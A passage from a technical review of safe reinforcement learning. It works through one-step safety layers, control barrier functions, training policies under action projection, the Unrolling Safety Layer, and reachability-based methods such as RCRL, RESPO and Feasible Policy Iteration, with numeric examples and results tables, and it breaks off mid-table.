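SafeRL-Kit also replaces the continuous signal with a binary cost and sets the limit at 0.02. The formula stays the same, but the signal no longer measures how close the danger is.

Suppose a car must stay below 1.5 m/s, and a throttle setting a between −1 and 1 changes its speed by 0.1a m/s in one step. At 1.45 m/s, any setting up to 0.5 is safe, and a layer that uses speed as its signal finds this limit exactly. With the binary cost, the correct prediction is 0 up to a = 0.5 and 1 above it, but the linear model can only fit a line through zero. If the data contain all settings equally often, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.56. A layer that allows a predicted cost of at most 0.02 then blocks every setting above 0.02/0.56, or about 0.04. This rules out almost all acceleration, although settings up to 0.5 are safe.

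When a danger is many steps away, the layer fails in the opposite direction. In the earlier example of a car 30 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s, the cost stays at zero until the crash, so the correct g is also zero and the layer does not correct the action until the crash is one step away.

### Several limits at once

The closed-form solution assumes that at most one limit affects the answer. Dalal and colleagues argue that this suits navigation, where one obstacle is usually the nearest, and they observed no problems in corners.

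The assumption can fail even when the proposed action breaks only one limit. Suppose the worked example has a second signal, currently at 0.45, with a limit of 0.5 and g = (−0.5, 1.5). The proposed action (0.8, 0.2) would lower this signal to 0.35, but correcting the action to (0.4, 0.2) to satisfy the first limit raises the prediction to 0.55, which breaks the second. The nearest action that satisfies both limits is about (0.4, 0.167).

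One remedy is to merge signals, for example by predicting the distance to the nearer of two walls. Another is to solve the problem for each combination of limits that might be active. *CALOS* (2026) does this for a quadrotor drone with five linear limits on its three-component torque. At most three independent limits can hold with equality at once, which leaves 26 combinations. The layer tries them in parallel and, among the torques that meet all five limits, keeps the one closest to the proposed torque.

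### Braking too late

Even an exact model of the next step would not make the layer safe, as the earlier braking example shows. The car can brake at up to 5 m/s², so it needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. Suppose the safety signal is the distance to the obstacle, and the layer acts every 0.1 seconds and predicts the next distance perfectly.

The car covers 2 m per step at this speed, so the layer predicts no violation until the obstacle is less than 2 m away. Full braking shortens the next step by only 2.5 cm. Strong braking from 1.98 m satisfies the limit for one more step, but no action does from 1.97 m, and the car hits the obstacle at more than 19 m/s. Braking 38 m earlier would have prevented the crash. With the learned linear model, the layer could intervene even later, because the model leaves out the 2 m that the car travels regardless of braking.

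Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that an action can have long-term effects, and they limit their claim to systems where adjusting one or a few steps is enough, given a reasonable margin. For this car, a fixed margin has to be about 40 m to work at 20 m/s. At 5 m/s the car can stop in 2.5 m, but the layer would still brake 40 m from the obstacle.

### When every action breaks the limit

By the time a one-step layer detects the obstacle, there may be no allowed action left. The learned model seldom predicts this, because it predicts that a zero action is safe whenever every signal is within its limit.

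Once a signal is over its limit, the formula can give an action that the machine cannot perform. If the signal in the worked example were 1.1 instead of 0.3, the first component of the action would have to be −1.2. If actions range from −1 to 1, the best available value is −1, which leaves the signal at 0.6, still over the limit.

Clipping the corrected action to the allowed range can also miss an action that meets the limit. Suppose the signal is 0.8, the limit is 0.5, g = (0.5, 0.5) and the proposed action is (−0.8, 0.8). The formula gives (−1.1, 0.5), which is clipped to (−1, 0.5). The predicted signal is then 0.55, which is still above the limit, whereas (−1, 0.4) would have met it. The optimisation problem should therefore include the action range as a constraint, although it then no longer has the simple closed-form solution.

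When no action satisfies every limit, a safety layer needs a rule for choosing the least bad action. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (2021), which extends Dalal's layer to several agents, makes the limits soft so that the optimiser can always return an action. Depending on the penalty for violations, the layer may then violate a limit even when a safe action exists. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) avoids this by first finding the smallest relaxation of the limits that makes some action possible, then choosing the best action within the relaxed limits.

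### Control barrier functions

Control engineers have a way to keep out of such states in the first place. They replace the distance with a signal that already accounts for the brakes. For the car, this is the distance left after an emergency stop:

h = distance − v²/10.

At 20 m/s, h is 10 m when the car is 50 m away, zero at 40 m and negative at 30 m. If b is the car's deceleration in m/s², h changes at a rate of −v(1 − b/5), so full braking (b = 5) holds it constant. A car that starts with h ≥ 0 can therefore keep h from becoming negative.

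Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the general definition. It applies to systems whose rate of change is f(x) + B(x)u, where x is the state, u is the action, f describes what the system does by itself and B describes the effect of the action. The safe set consists of the states with h(x) ≥ 0. The function h is a control barrier function if every state has an available action for which

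rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

with α a positive constant (the full definition allows other increasing functions of h). The safety margin h may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. Any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys this condition keeps the system in the safe set for all time, provided the slope of h is not zero at the boundary.

A barrier filter picks the action closest to the proposed one among those that meet the condition. Because the condition is linear in u, the solution with one constraint and no action limits is the same projection that Dalal and colleagues use. In the braking example, the condition becomes b ≥ 5(1 − αh/v). The table compares the least braking each method requires at 20 m/s, with α = 1 per second for the barrier filter and an exact model for the one-step layer.

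| Distance to obstacle | Barrier filter (m/s²) | One-step layer (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0 | 0 |
| 50 m | 2.5 | 0 |
| 40 m | 5 | 0 |
| 30 m | 7.5 (impossible) | 0 |
| 1.98 m | 14.5 (impossible) | 4 |

The barrier filter starts braking just inside 60 m and, from a safe start, keeps the car out of the states in the last two rows. Older conditions required h not to fall anywhere in the safe set. This car would then have to brake fully whenever it moved, even a kilometre from the obstacle.

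The theorem is about continuous time, whereas a learning agent acts in steps. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, give a version for steps, which with h positive on the safe side reads

h at the next step ≥ (1 − η) × h now, with η between 0 and 1.

At η = 1, the condition only requires h to be non-negative at the next step. If h is the gap between a safety signal and its limit, this is the learned layer's rule. The essential difference between the two methods is therefore the choice of h rather than the projection, because a barrier guarantees that an allowed action will still exist after the next step, while a raw signal such as distance does not.

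### Where the barrier comes from

The learned layer needs a measured signal and recorded steps. A barrier filter also needs the equations of the system, the derivatives of h and proof that the condition can be met within the limits of the motors and brakes. Ames and colleagues describe one way to obtain such an h. The designer picks an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines h(x) as the worst safety margin that the manoeuvre would produce from x. For the car, this gives the stopping-distance formula. The manoeuvre is then always allowed. But for complicated systems, h may have no formula, and computing it and its slope by simulation takes a lot of computation as the number of state variables grows.

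*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* shows why a machine's physical limits matter. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) simulated a cruise controller that keeps at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead. With a barrier that assumed unlimited wheel force, the controller kept the gap but exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration. They then built two barriers that respect a maximum braking force. One covers the largest possible safe set if rolling resistance is ignored. The other has a much simpler formula but excludes some states from which the car could brake in time.

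The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If a wet road cuts the car's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s rises from 40 to 50 m. A filter that still uses 5 m/s² can let the car get within 40 m of an obstacle at that speed, and the car then hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the unknown part of the dynamics from data, and Kushwaha and Biron warn that errors in these estimates can invalidate the guarantee.

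*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches. It keeps the optimisation problem of a conventional predictive filter but uses reinforcement learning to learn the filter's parameters without an explicit model. A separate test can then certify that the filter keeps the system safe over time. The paper reports fewer interventions than with the baselines, but leaves uncertainty in the system to future work.

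### What a cautious barrier costs

A designer who is unsure how strong the brakes are can base h on a weaker deceleration. If h is based on 4 m/s² and the real brakes can deliver 5 m/s², the car has braking in reserve, so it can recover if noise pushes it slightly outside the safe set. It would have no reserve if h were based on the full 5 m/s².

Too much caution removes useful behaviour. Assuming a braking deceleration of 2.5 m/s² doubles the calculated stopping distance at 20 m/s to 80 m, so the filter forbids every state between 40 and 80 m at that speed, although the car could stop from all of them. A small α has a similar effect even if h is exact. At α = 0.25 per second, the filter starts braking at 120 m instead of 60 m. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) reduces this caution by adapting the barrier condition to changing control limits and noise,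 and demonstrates the method on cruise control.

Kushwaha and Biron note that barrier filters can severely restrict a learning agent's exploration when the safe set is small. If the best route passes through states that the filter wrongly forbids, the agent never tries it, so its training data contain no evidence that the route was safe.

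## Training a policy whose actions are corrected

If a safety layer is active during training, the agent gathers experience with actions its policy did not choose. Suppose the policy proposes (0.8, 0.2) and the layer changes it to (0.4, 0.2). The reward and the next state result from (0.4, 0.2), but training has to improve the network that proposed (0.8, 0.2). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) warns that if training ignores the projection, the corrected policy is safe but may earn less reward than the best safe policy.

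### Correction in the environment or in the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train a policy with a safety layer. An engineer can treat the layer as part of the environment, so that the agent learns from experience what happens when it proposes a given action. The engineer can also treat the layer as the last step of the policy and differentiate through it. Below, μ is the proposed action and a is the corrected one.

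| | Layer in the environment | Layer in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Action in the stored data | μ | a |
| Action the critic evaluates | μ | a, with the next action in its target also corrected |
| Gradient that reaches a deterministic policy | The critic's slope at μ | The critic's slope at a, multiplied by the layer's derivative |
| Change to the training algorithm | None | Needs a differentiable layer |

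In theory, both designs have the same best achievable return. In each, the policy proposes an action and the layer corrects it, so a given network produces the same behaviour either way. The proof assumes that each state has a convex, non-empty set of safe actions.

For some algorithms, such as A2C (advantage actor-critic), even the training updates are identical in both designs. A2C trains a randomised policy with a critic that evaluates only states. Its policy update raises or lowers the probability of the proposed action, and the size of the update depends on rewards and state values, which are the same in both designs. The choice of design matters for TD3 because its critic takes an action as input. The analysis does not cover PPO or SAC.

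### Action aliasing

In the previous section's worked example, g = (0.5, 0) and the first component of the action can be at most 0.4. The layer therefore turns (0.6, 0.2), (0.8, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.2) into the same action, (0.4, 0.2). All three proposals produce the same reward and next state. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

When the safety layer is part of the environment, an exact critic gives all three proposals the same value. The critic is flat in the proposed action's first component above 0.4, so its slope there does not move the policy back towards the limit.

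With the layer in the policy, the information disappears in the layer's derivative. When one linear limit is active, differentiating the closed-form correction with respect to μ gives

∂a/∂μ = I − ggᵀ/(gᵀg).

Multiplying this matrix by g gives zero, so no gradient along g reaches the policy. For g = (0.5, 0), the matrix has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). If the critic's gradient at (0.4, 0.2) is (−3, 2), the policy receives (0, 2). Training therefore changes only the second component, although the agent would receive more reward if the first component fell below 0.4.

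Losing part of the gradient does not always matter. If the gradient were (3, 2) instead, the missing part would push the proposed action further over the limit, and the executed action would stay at 0.4. The loss does harm when the best action lies inside the safe set and the policy proposes one outside it.

Two active limits can prevent the policy from learning from a state. The previous section added a second limit with g = (−0.5, 1.5), which moved the corrected action to about (0.4, 0.167). Both limits are active there, and the layer still corrects the proposal to the same corner after any small change. The layer's derivative is therefore zero, and the policy learns nothing about either component of the action.

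If the critics were exact, the two designs would give a deterministic policy the same gradient, by the chain rule. In practice, the environment design has an advantage because its critic is imperfect. A network fitted to a finite sample tends to smooth out the corner at the limit, which leaves some slope beyond it. With the layer in the policy, the layer's derivative along g is exactly zero, however well the critic fits. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that aliasing does more damage in this design.

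A randomised policy can get unstuck because its proposals vary. If its proposals for the first component have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about one in 44 falls below 0.4. The layer does not change the first component in those cases, so the policy can learn that lower values earn more reward.

*Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) identified the vanishing gradient as a general problem of projection layers and proposed updating the policy without differentiating through the projection. It takes a Frank–Wolfe step from the current allowed action towards the allowed action furthest along the critic's gradient, then trains the policy to output the resulting action. *FlowPG* (2024) notes that the problem is worst early in training and uses normalizing flows instead. These are invertible networks, so different inputs always produce different actions.

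### Penalties for being corrected

When the safety layer is treated as part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract w‖μ − a‖² from the reward, where w is a weight. At w = 1, the proposals of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 in the example incur penalties of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.36, so the critic's gradient points back towards the limit. Because the critic estimates the sum of future rewards, the penalty also discourages actions that lead to corrections later. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work, including experiments on a real quadrotor, in which penalties proportional to the correction often did better than constant penalties or none. But the penalty changes the objective, and a large w can make the agent give up reward to avoid being corrected.

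A reward penalty cannot solve the problem when the layer is part of the policy, because the layer's derivative still removes part of the critic's gradient. An alternative is to add w‖μ − a‖² to the policy's loss, where μ is the proposed action and a is the corrected one. This per-sample loss shrinks the gap between μ and a by a fraction at each gradient step, so it pulls proposals to the limit but not past it. It also does not account for corrections at later time steps.

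Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a separate network that estimates the discounted sum of future penalties. Its training target is

w‖μ − a‖² + γ × its estimate for the next state and proposal.

A critic that predicts future corrections takes the proposed action as input, so its gradient reaches the policy without passing through the safety layer. This gradient can move proposed actions into the interior of the safe set if that avoids later corrections. Training the critic requires both the proposed and the corrected action.

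### Returns and training time

Markgraf and colleagues tested these variants with TD3 and A2C on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point robot around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The layers used known models of each system to choose safe actions, so the tests compare the variants' returns. They trained each variant seven times. The table gives mean test returns for TD3, using the best of four weights w for each remedy. Values closer to zero are better.

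| Task | Environment | Environment, reward penalty | Policy | Policy, per-sample loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the policy design is clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several runs never converged. With a remedy, it has the best result on every task except the quadrotor, where the reward penalty is ahead by less than the spread between runs. The penalty critic does best where safe actions also earn high reward, as in balancing. The per-sample loss does best in navigation, where the shortest path runs along the edge of an obstacle and the best safe action is usually at the limit of what is safe.

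The table overstates the remedies' performance, because the weight for each was chosen using the test returns. A poor choice of weight can greatly reduce the return. On the pendulum, raising w from 0.1 to 2 lowered the return of the penalised environment design from −13.2 to −45.5. The per-sample figures for the energy task are also doubtful, because the paper's appendix lists the same numbers for TD3 and A2C.

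On the pendulum, a reward penalty raised A2C's return from −177 to −25, and the per-sample loss raised it to −7. In navigation, all the remedies made A2C worse. Plain A2C scored −19.5 there, better than any version of TD3.

Most of these policies still need the safety layer to stay safe after training. On the quadrotor, the layer intervened about 194 times per episode with plain TD3 in the environment design, 46 times with the best reward penalty and 135 times with the best penalty critic.

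Putting the layer in the policy made training 3.6 to 12.5 times slower, because the software had to solve and differentiate an optimisation problem for every sample. Markgraf and colleagues therefore recommend the plain environment design as a strong baseline, especially where a penalty weight is hard to set. Most of the extra time should disappear if the projection has a closed form.

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) uses such a projection to train a four-legged robot to navigate with SAC. Its safety layer predicts whether the robot could still stop without hitting anything. It checks 120 obstacle directions at 20 future moments and combines the conditions into one smooth constraint. The replay buffer stores the corrected action, and the policy's gradient passes through the projection.

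They also tried replacing the projection's derivative with the identity matrix, which passes the critic's whole gradient to the policy. Success in a simulated environment very different from the training one fell from 61.4% to 6.2%, probably because the identity keeps pushing proposed actions away from the safe set. If the critic's gradient at the corrected action is (3, 2), the first component of the proposed action keeps rising while that of the executed action stays at 0.4. Restoring the gradient along g therefore helps only if the restored gradient points back towards the safe set, as the gradient of a penalty does.

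### The Unrolling Safety Layer

Zhang and colleagues introduced the Unrolling Safety Layer (USL) in the same 2022 paper that sorts safety methods into optimisation, correction and recovery. USL combines optimisation and correction, using one cost critic for both. Its name comes from deep unrolling, which builds the iterations of an optimisation procedure into a network's computation.

In the optimisation stage, the policy learns with the fixed exact penalty described earlier, with weight κ = 5 and cost limit δ = 0.1. The correction stage starts from the policy's action and checks its predicted long-term cost, Q_c(s, a). While this exceeds 0.1, it repeats

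a ← a − 0.05 × ∇ₐQ_c(s, a)/‖∇ₐQ_c(s, a)‖∞,

up to 20 times. The denominator is the largest absolute component of the gradient, so that component of the action moves by exactly 0.05 and the others move by less.

For example, suppose the policy proposes (0.8, 0.2) with a predicted cost of 0.34, and the gradient is (1.2, −0.3). Dividing by 1.2 gives (1, −0.25), so one step moves the action to (0.75, 0.2125) and lowers the predicted cost by about 0.064. If the gradient stays the same, four steps reach (0.6, 0.25) with a predicted cost of 0.085, and the correction stops.

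Twenty steps of 0.05 can move a component by at most 1. Zhang and colleagues chose these settings so that the layer could bring an action from 1 down to 0. But if 1 is full throttle and −1 is full braking, the layer cannot turn one into the other. The correction also takes no account of reward. For both reasons, the policy itself should propose actions close to the best safe one, which the penalty is meant to encourage.

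USL fits neither of the two designs above. According to the published pseudocode, the buffer stores the corrected action, as in the policy design. But the policy update evaluates the uncorrected proposal with both critics, and no gradient passes through the correction, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as differentiable. Bypassing the correction avoids the zero derivative, but the critics must then evaluate proposals that the agent may never have executed, because the layer changed them first.

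### Looking further than one step

In the earlier braking example, the one-step layer predicted no danger until the last 2 m, but USL's critic estimates cost over the whole future. Suppose the car is 41 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the brakes need 40 m, and the policy will brake fully from the next step on. If the car keeps its speed for another 0.1 seconds, it will be 39 m away and unable to stop. The crash comes about 35 steps later, so an accurate critic would predict a cost of 0.99^35, or about 0.70. This exceeds the limit of 0.1, so the layer would brake while the car can still stop. A binary cost is enough because the critic's estimates for earlier states include the discounted cost of the later crash.

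Both the penalty and the safety layer depend on the critic's accuracy. If the critic predicts a cost of 0.05 where the true value is 0.5, the penalty is zero and the layer leaves the action unchanged. The layer can also fail where every action has nearly the same predicted cost, because the true gradient there is close to zero and the computed one may be mostly noise. Normalisation scales this noise up to full steps of 0.05, and 20 of them can move the action far in an arbitrary direction. Even with an accurate critic, the iterations do not always converge to a local optimum, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If the predicted cost is still over the limit after 20 steps, the agent executes the last action anyway.

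The pseudocode also introduces a mismatch, because the critic's training target assumes that the policy's next action is not corrected, whereas in use the layer corrects it. Q_c therefore estimates the cost if only the current action is corrected. When later corrections would reduce cost, this estimate is too high and makes USL more cautious than necessary.

Later work tries to make the safety critic more reliable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a group of critics to predict whether a walking robot will avoid failure over a fixed number of steps, and give more weight to the pessimistic ones. They keep failures in a separate buffer so that the critics still train on them once the policy rarely fails. They found that a longer horizon prevents more delayed failures but makes the critics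 harder to train, and can make them too cautious under unfamiliar conditions.

### What each stage of USL contributes

Zhang and colleagues trained USL on two tasks, removing each stage in turn. In SpeedLimit, a four-legged robot earns reward for running forward and incurs cost when it goes too fast. In PathTracking, a quadrotor follows a circular path and incurs cost when it leaves the permitted area.

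| Version | SpeedLimit: return | SpeedLimit: episode cost rate (%) | SpeedLimit: total cost rate (%) | PathTracking: return | PathTracking: episode cost rate (%) | PathTracking: total cost rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 966 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 242 | 0.09 | 5.35 |
| Penalty only | 1,016 | 5.05 | 2.53 | 242 | 0.49 | 8.74 |
| Correction only | 989 | 38.87 | 13.25 | 212 | 0.62 | 18.24 |
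| Neither | 1,382 | 95.34 | 62.56 | 245 | 24.20 | 42.22 |

In SpeedLimit, the penalty accounts for most of the reduction in speeding. Adding the correction cuts the remaining episode cost rate by a factor of eight and lowers the return by 5%. With the correction alone, the robot still speeds in more than a third of its steps. Zhang and colleagues explain that a policy trained without the penalty proposes actions too far from the safe ones.

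The critic's training target probably makes this worse. If the uncorrected policy speeds in 95% of its steps, as the unconstrained one does, its discounted future cost is about 95 whatever the robot does now. No single action can bring that below the limit of 0.1, so the layer uses all 20 of its correction steps without reaching it.

In PathTracking, either stage alone brings the episode cost rate below 1%, but the correction alone reduces the return by 12%. The episode cost rates in this table may be only half the correct values. The paper's main comparison gives 48.40% for the unconstrained policy and 0.17% for the full method, about twice the rates in this table, although the total cost rates match almost exactly. If the rates for the single stages should also be doubled, the correction alone leaves an episode cost rate of about 1.2%.

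### The price in computing time

Each correction step needs the gradient of the cost critic with respect to the action. On a desktop computer with an Intel i7-9700K processor and an RTX 2070 graphics card, USL took 2.5 milliseconds on average to choose an action. This allows 400 decisions per second, compared with 2,000 for unconstrained TD3 and 1,250 for the linear safety layer. USL's rate is based on its average time, but a real-time controller also has to allow for the slowest steps.

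Zhang and colleagues found that five iterations were enough at most steps of SpeedLimit, so a lower cap could save time there with little loss of safety. *FAITH* (2026) replaces the online search with a second network, which takes the state and the proposed action and outputs a correction in one pass. Training rewards this network for satisfying the learned critic's condition while changing the action as little as possible. The correction then takes less computation when actions have many components, but its safety depends on the accuracy of both the critic and the correction network.

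## Learning which states can be kept safe

A barrier filter needs a formula for the states from which an emergency manoeuvre still works, but no such formula is known for most robots. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, computes this region from the system's dynamics and its constraint. The classical method solves a differential equation on a grid of states, and the grid becomes impractically large as the number of state variables grows. At 50 points per variable, a system with two variables needs 2,500 grid points, while a drone flying in a vertical plane, which has six, needs more than 15 billion. The algorithms in this section instead train a critic to estimate the region from experience.

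### The worst moment ahead

Reachability methods describe safety with a function h(s) that is at most zero in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. If a car must stay at least 2 m from other vehicles, for example, h can be 2 minus the distance to the nearest one. The safety value of a state under a given policy is the largest h on the path that follows:

V_h(s) = max over t ≥ 0 of h(s_t).

If this value is zero or less, every future step is safe, and the state is feasible under that policy. The largest feasible region contains every state that at least one policy can keep safe forever. This definition of "feasible" is stricter than the one in the cost-based methods, whose limits usually allow some future cost.

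Suppose a policy leads through states with h = −3, −1, 0.5 and −2. The maximum is 0.5, so the first state is infeasible under that policy. A binary cost is 0, 0, 1 and 0 on the same path. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum is 0.98, which is below a limit of 1. The table compares the two measures on this path and four others.

| Values of h along the path | Largest h | Discounted binary cost |
|---|---|---|
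| −3, −1, 0.5, −2 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| −3, −1, 5, −2 | 5 | 0.98 |
| −3, −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.95 |
| −3, −1, −0.1, −2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| −3, −3, −3, −3 | −3 | 0 |

A limit of 0.1 on the binary cost would also reject the first path, and without randomness a limit of exactly zero gives the same region as the maximum. But a network's cost estimate is rarely exactly zero, so cost-based methods need a hand-chosen positive limit. The safety value has a natural boundary at zero, with meaningful values on both sides.

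A signed h also distinguishes a slight violation from a severe one and a near miss from a wide margin, while the binary cost is the same within each pair. A critic trained on signed h therefore learns about danger from near misses as well as violations, while one trained on binary cost learns only from violations. The largest h along a path doesn't measure how long the agent stays in danger, so it is the same for the first and third paths even though the agent is in danger twice as long in the third.

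A signed h requires a measurable quantity such as distance. In Safety Gym, Yu and colleagues had to approximate distance and relative speed from the robot's lidar and speedometer readings, using the closest obstacle when there were several. They also point out that reachability can handle budgets. For example, if h is minus the remaining fuel, a positive value means that the agent has exceeded its fuel budget.

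### Why the recursion needs a discount

The maximum over a whole path follows from one step at a time:

V_h(s) = max{h(s), V_h(s′)},

where s′ is the next state. Working backwards along the first path in the table gives −2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. To find the largest feasible region, the equation uses the next action that leads to the lowest value.

This equation can have more than one solution. For a robot parked forever at h = −3, it reads V_h = max{−3, V_h}. The right answer, −3, satisfies it, but so does 5 or any other number above −3. A critic that started at 5 would never correct itself. Learning algorithms therefore use a discounted version:

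V_h(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s′)}.

For the parked robot, −3 is now the only solution. In general, each full update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so repeated updates converge from any initial guess.

The discount also introduces an error that can only make a state look safer than it is. It mixes the present h into a maximum that is at least as large, so it can lower the value but never raise it. For the path −3, −1, 0.5, −2, if h stays at −2 afterwards, the first state's value falls from 0.5 to 0.45. This is harmless because the value is still positive, which correctly marks the state as unsafe. If h instead stays at −3 for n steps and then reaches 0.5, the discounted value is 3.5γⁿ − 3, which at γ = 0.99 is negative for n ≥ 16. Even a perfect solution of the discounted equation would then call the state safe, although a violation is certain. With γ = 0.999, this happens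 only when the violation is at least 155 steps away.

### Reachability Constrained RL

An agent that always minimises V_h stays as far from danger as possible and earns little reward. The safest action is necessary only at the edge of the feasible region. Reachability Constrained RL (RCRL), published in 2022, therefore learns the safety value V_h of the policy being trained and uses it as a constraint. If the starting state is feasible, RCRL maximises return subject to V_h(s) ≤ 0; otherwise, it ignores reward and minimises V_h(s).

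RCRL enforces the constraint with a multiplier network like the one in Feasible Actor-Critic. The policy minimises

−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s)Q_h(s, π(s)),

where Q_h estimates the largest h after an action. As in Feasible Actor-Critic, λ(s) keeps growing at infeasible states, until it outweighs the reward. Inside the region Q_h is negative, so λ(s) can fall again even though the limit is zero.

Yu and colleagues prove that training converges almost surely to a locally optimal policy. If the starting states cover all of the largest feasible region, every policy that satisfies the constraint keeps that entire region safe. The convergence proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a system without randomness, smooth networks, and at least one policy that the network can represent and that satisfies the constraint. Yu and colleagues concede that these conditions may be strict and idealised.

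The first test of the method used a point that moves along a line with acceleration of at most 0.5 and must stay between −5 and 5. Stopping from speed v takes v² units, so a point moving right at speed 2 is feasible only if it is at least 4 units from the right edge. The learned feasible region closely matched a numerical solution of the reachability problem.

An off-policy version of RCRL, Reachable Actor-Critic (RAC), learned to fly a simulated drone around a vertical circle while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5. The final policy never broke the limits and tracked the circle closely within them. SAC with a single multiplier earned a higher return but often left the permitted range. In Safety Gym, an on-policy version had the lowest violation rate and matched or exceeded the returns of the constrained baselines. RCRL is not designed to be safe during training, and it violates constraints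 more often early on because it explores the edge of the feasible region.

### RESPO and random outcomes

RCRL's recursion works only if each action has one outcome. Suppose h is −0.5 now, and the next state's safety value is −1 or 0.9 with equal probability. Averaging the next value gives −0.05, so the recursion classifies the state as safe despite a 50% chance of violation. The worst values on the two paths are −0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.2.

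Ganai, Gong and colleagues, in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2023, replace the worst value with φ(s), the probability of ever reaching a violation. In an unsafe state φ is 1, and in any other state it is the average φ of the next state. This recursion is exact even with randomness. Their algorithm, RESPO, aims to maximise

E[(1 − φ\*(s))V(s) − φ\*(s)V_c(s)],

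where φ\* is the risk under a safest policy and V_c is the discounted sum of violation sizes. If φ\* is 0.3, return has a weight of 0.7 and cost a weight of 0.3. A further constraint requires V_c to be zero with probability 1 − φ\*.

RESPO uses the discounted sum of costs because minimising the maximum cost gives the agent no reason to leave an unsafe state. For a robot at h = 1, the maximum is 1 whether it leaves on the next step or stays there forever. At γ = 0.99, the discounted sum is 1 if it leaves and 100 if it stays.

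Ganai and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic system with a discount factor close enough to 1, the best policy under their objective returns to its feasible region whenever some policy can, and does so with the smallest possible discounted violation. They also prove convergence to a local optimum for finite problems, including those with randomness. As in RCRL, the convergence proof requires the critics to learn faster than the policy and the multiplier to learn slowest. The risk estimate must learn at a rate between those of the policy and the multiplier.

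This order matters in practice, since raising or lowering the risk estimator's learning rate by a factor of 10 or 100 reduced return in both tasks tested. According to Ganai and colleagues, a fast estimator learns the risk of the current policy, which may be much higher than that of the safest one. With a slow estimator, the multiplier can grow too large before the risk estimate becomes useful.

The trained network also discounts future violations when estimating φ. At γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to occur in 100 steps has an estimated risk of only 0.37, so the policy still weights return by 0.63 in that state.

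On HalfCheetah, RESPO had no violations and the highest return of the safety methods. On Point-Button, RCRL received slightly more reward than RESPO but had more than three times as many violations. In four other comparisons, replacing RESPO's summed cost with the worst value V_h, while keeping the risk estimate, led to high costs. PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of zero was safe but received almost no reward.

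These results support summed cost as a training signal, but the comparison may be unfair to RCRL. Ganai and colleagues define h as zero in every safe state. If they trained RCRL on that h, its critic could not distinguish narrowly avoiding a violation from staying far from one.

### Feasible Policy Iteration

RCRL and RESPO both depend on a multiplier, which can oscillate. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) removes the multiplier by updating the policy differently inside and outside its current feasible region. The objective is to find, among policies that keep every state in the largest feasible region safe, the one with the highest return from each of those states.

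The algorithm first computes the current policy's return and finds its feasible region. For the region, it uses

F(s) = γ^N,

where N is the number of steps before the first violation. If a violation never comes, F is zero. Outside the region, the new policy chooses the action that leads to the lowest F, which either postpones the violation or brings the agent into the region. Inside, it chooses the action with the highest return among those that keep the agent inside.

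Suppose the car from the earlier braking example starts with a policy that brakes at only 2.5 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs 80 m to stop, so at that speed the region begins 80 m from the obstacle. The update for states outside the region favours harder braking. Once the car brakes there at the full 5 m/s², it needs only 40 m to stop, so the region expands to include states between 40 and 80 m from the obstacle. At the next update, the policy can learn to brake later. A larger region can therefore raise return as well as safety, because it leaves more actions to choose from.

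Yang and colleagues prove that the region never shrinks from one round to the next and that return inside it never falls. They also prove that, after k rounds, F differs from its optimum by at most γ^k times the initial difference. Since F is between 0 and 1, the policy after 100 rounds avoids violations for at least 100 steps from every feasible state. Return converges at the same rate, but only towards the best return available to policies that stay in the region as it was at the round from which k is counted. As the region grows, counting from a later round gives a better limit. All these results require a finite, deterministic system and exact tables.

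Feasible Policy Iteration quickly reached zero violations and the best possible return in four grid worlds small enough for it to use tables. Q-learning with a Lagrange multiplier converged more slowly and oscillated. A multiplier has to grow until the penalty for violations outweighs the reward, whereas Feasible Policy Iteration rules out an action as soon as F shows it is infeasible.

For continuous tasks, Yang and colleagues combine the method with SAC and train a network to estimate F after each action. They treat estimates below 0.1 as feasible. This threshold still allows a violation far in the future, as a cost limit of 0.1 does. Inside the feasible region, a logarithmic penalty grows without bound as the estimate approaches 0.1.

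They tested this version, FPI-SAC, on four control tasks, starting episodes from a grid of feasible states. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | FPI-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
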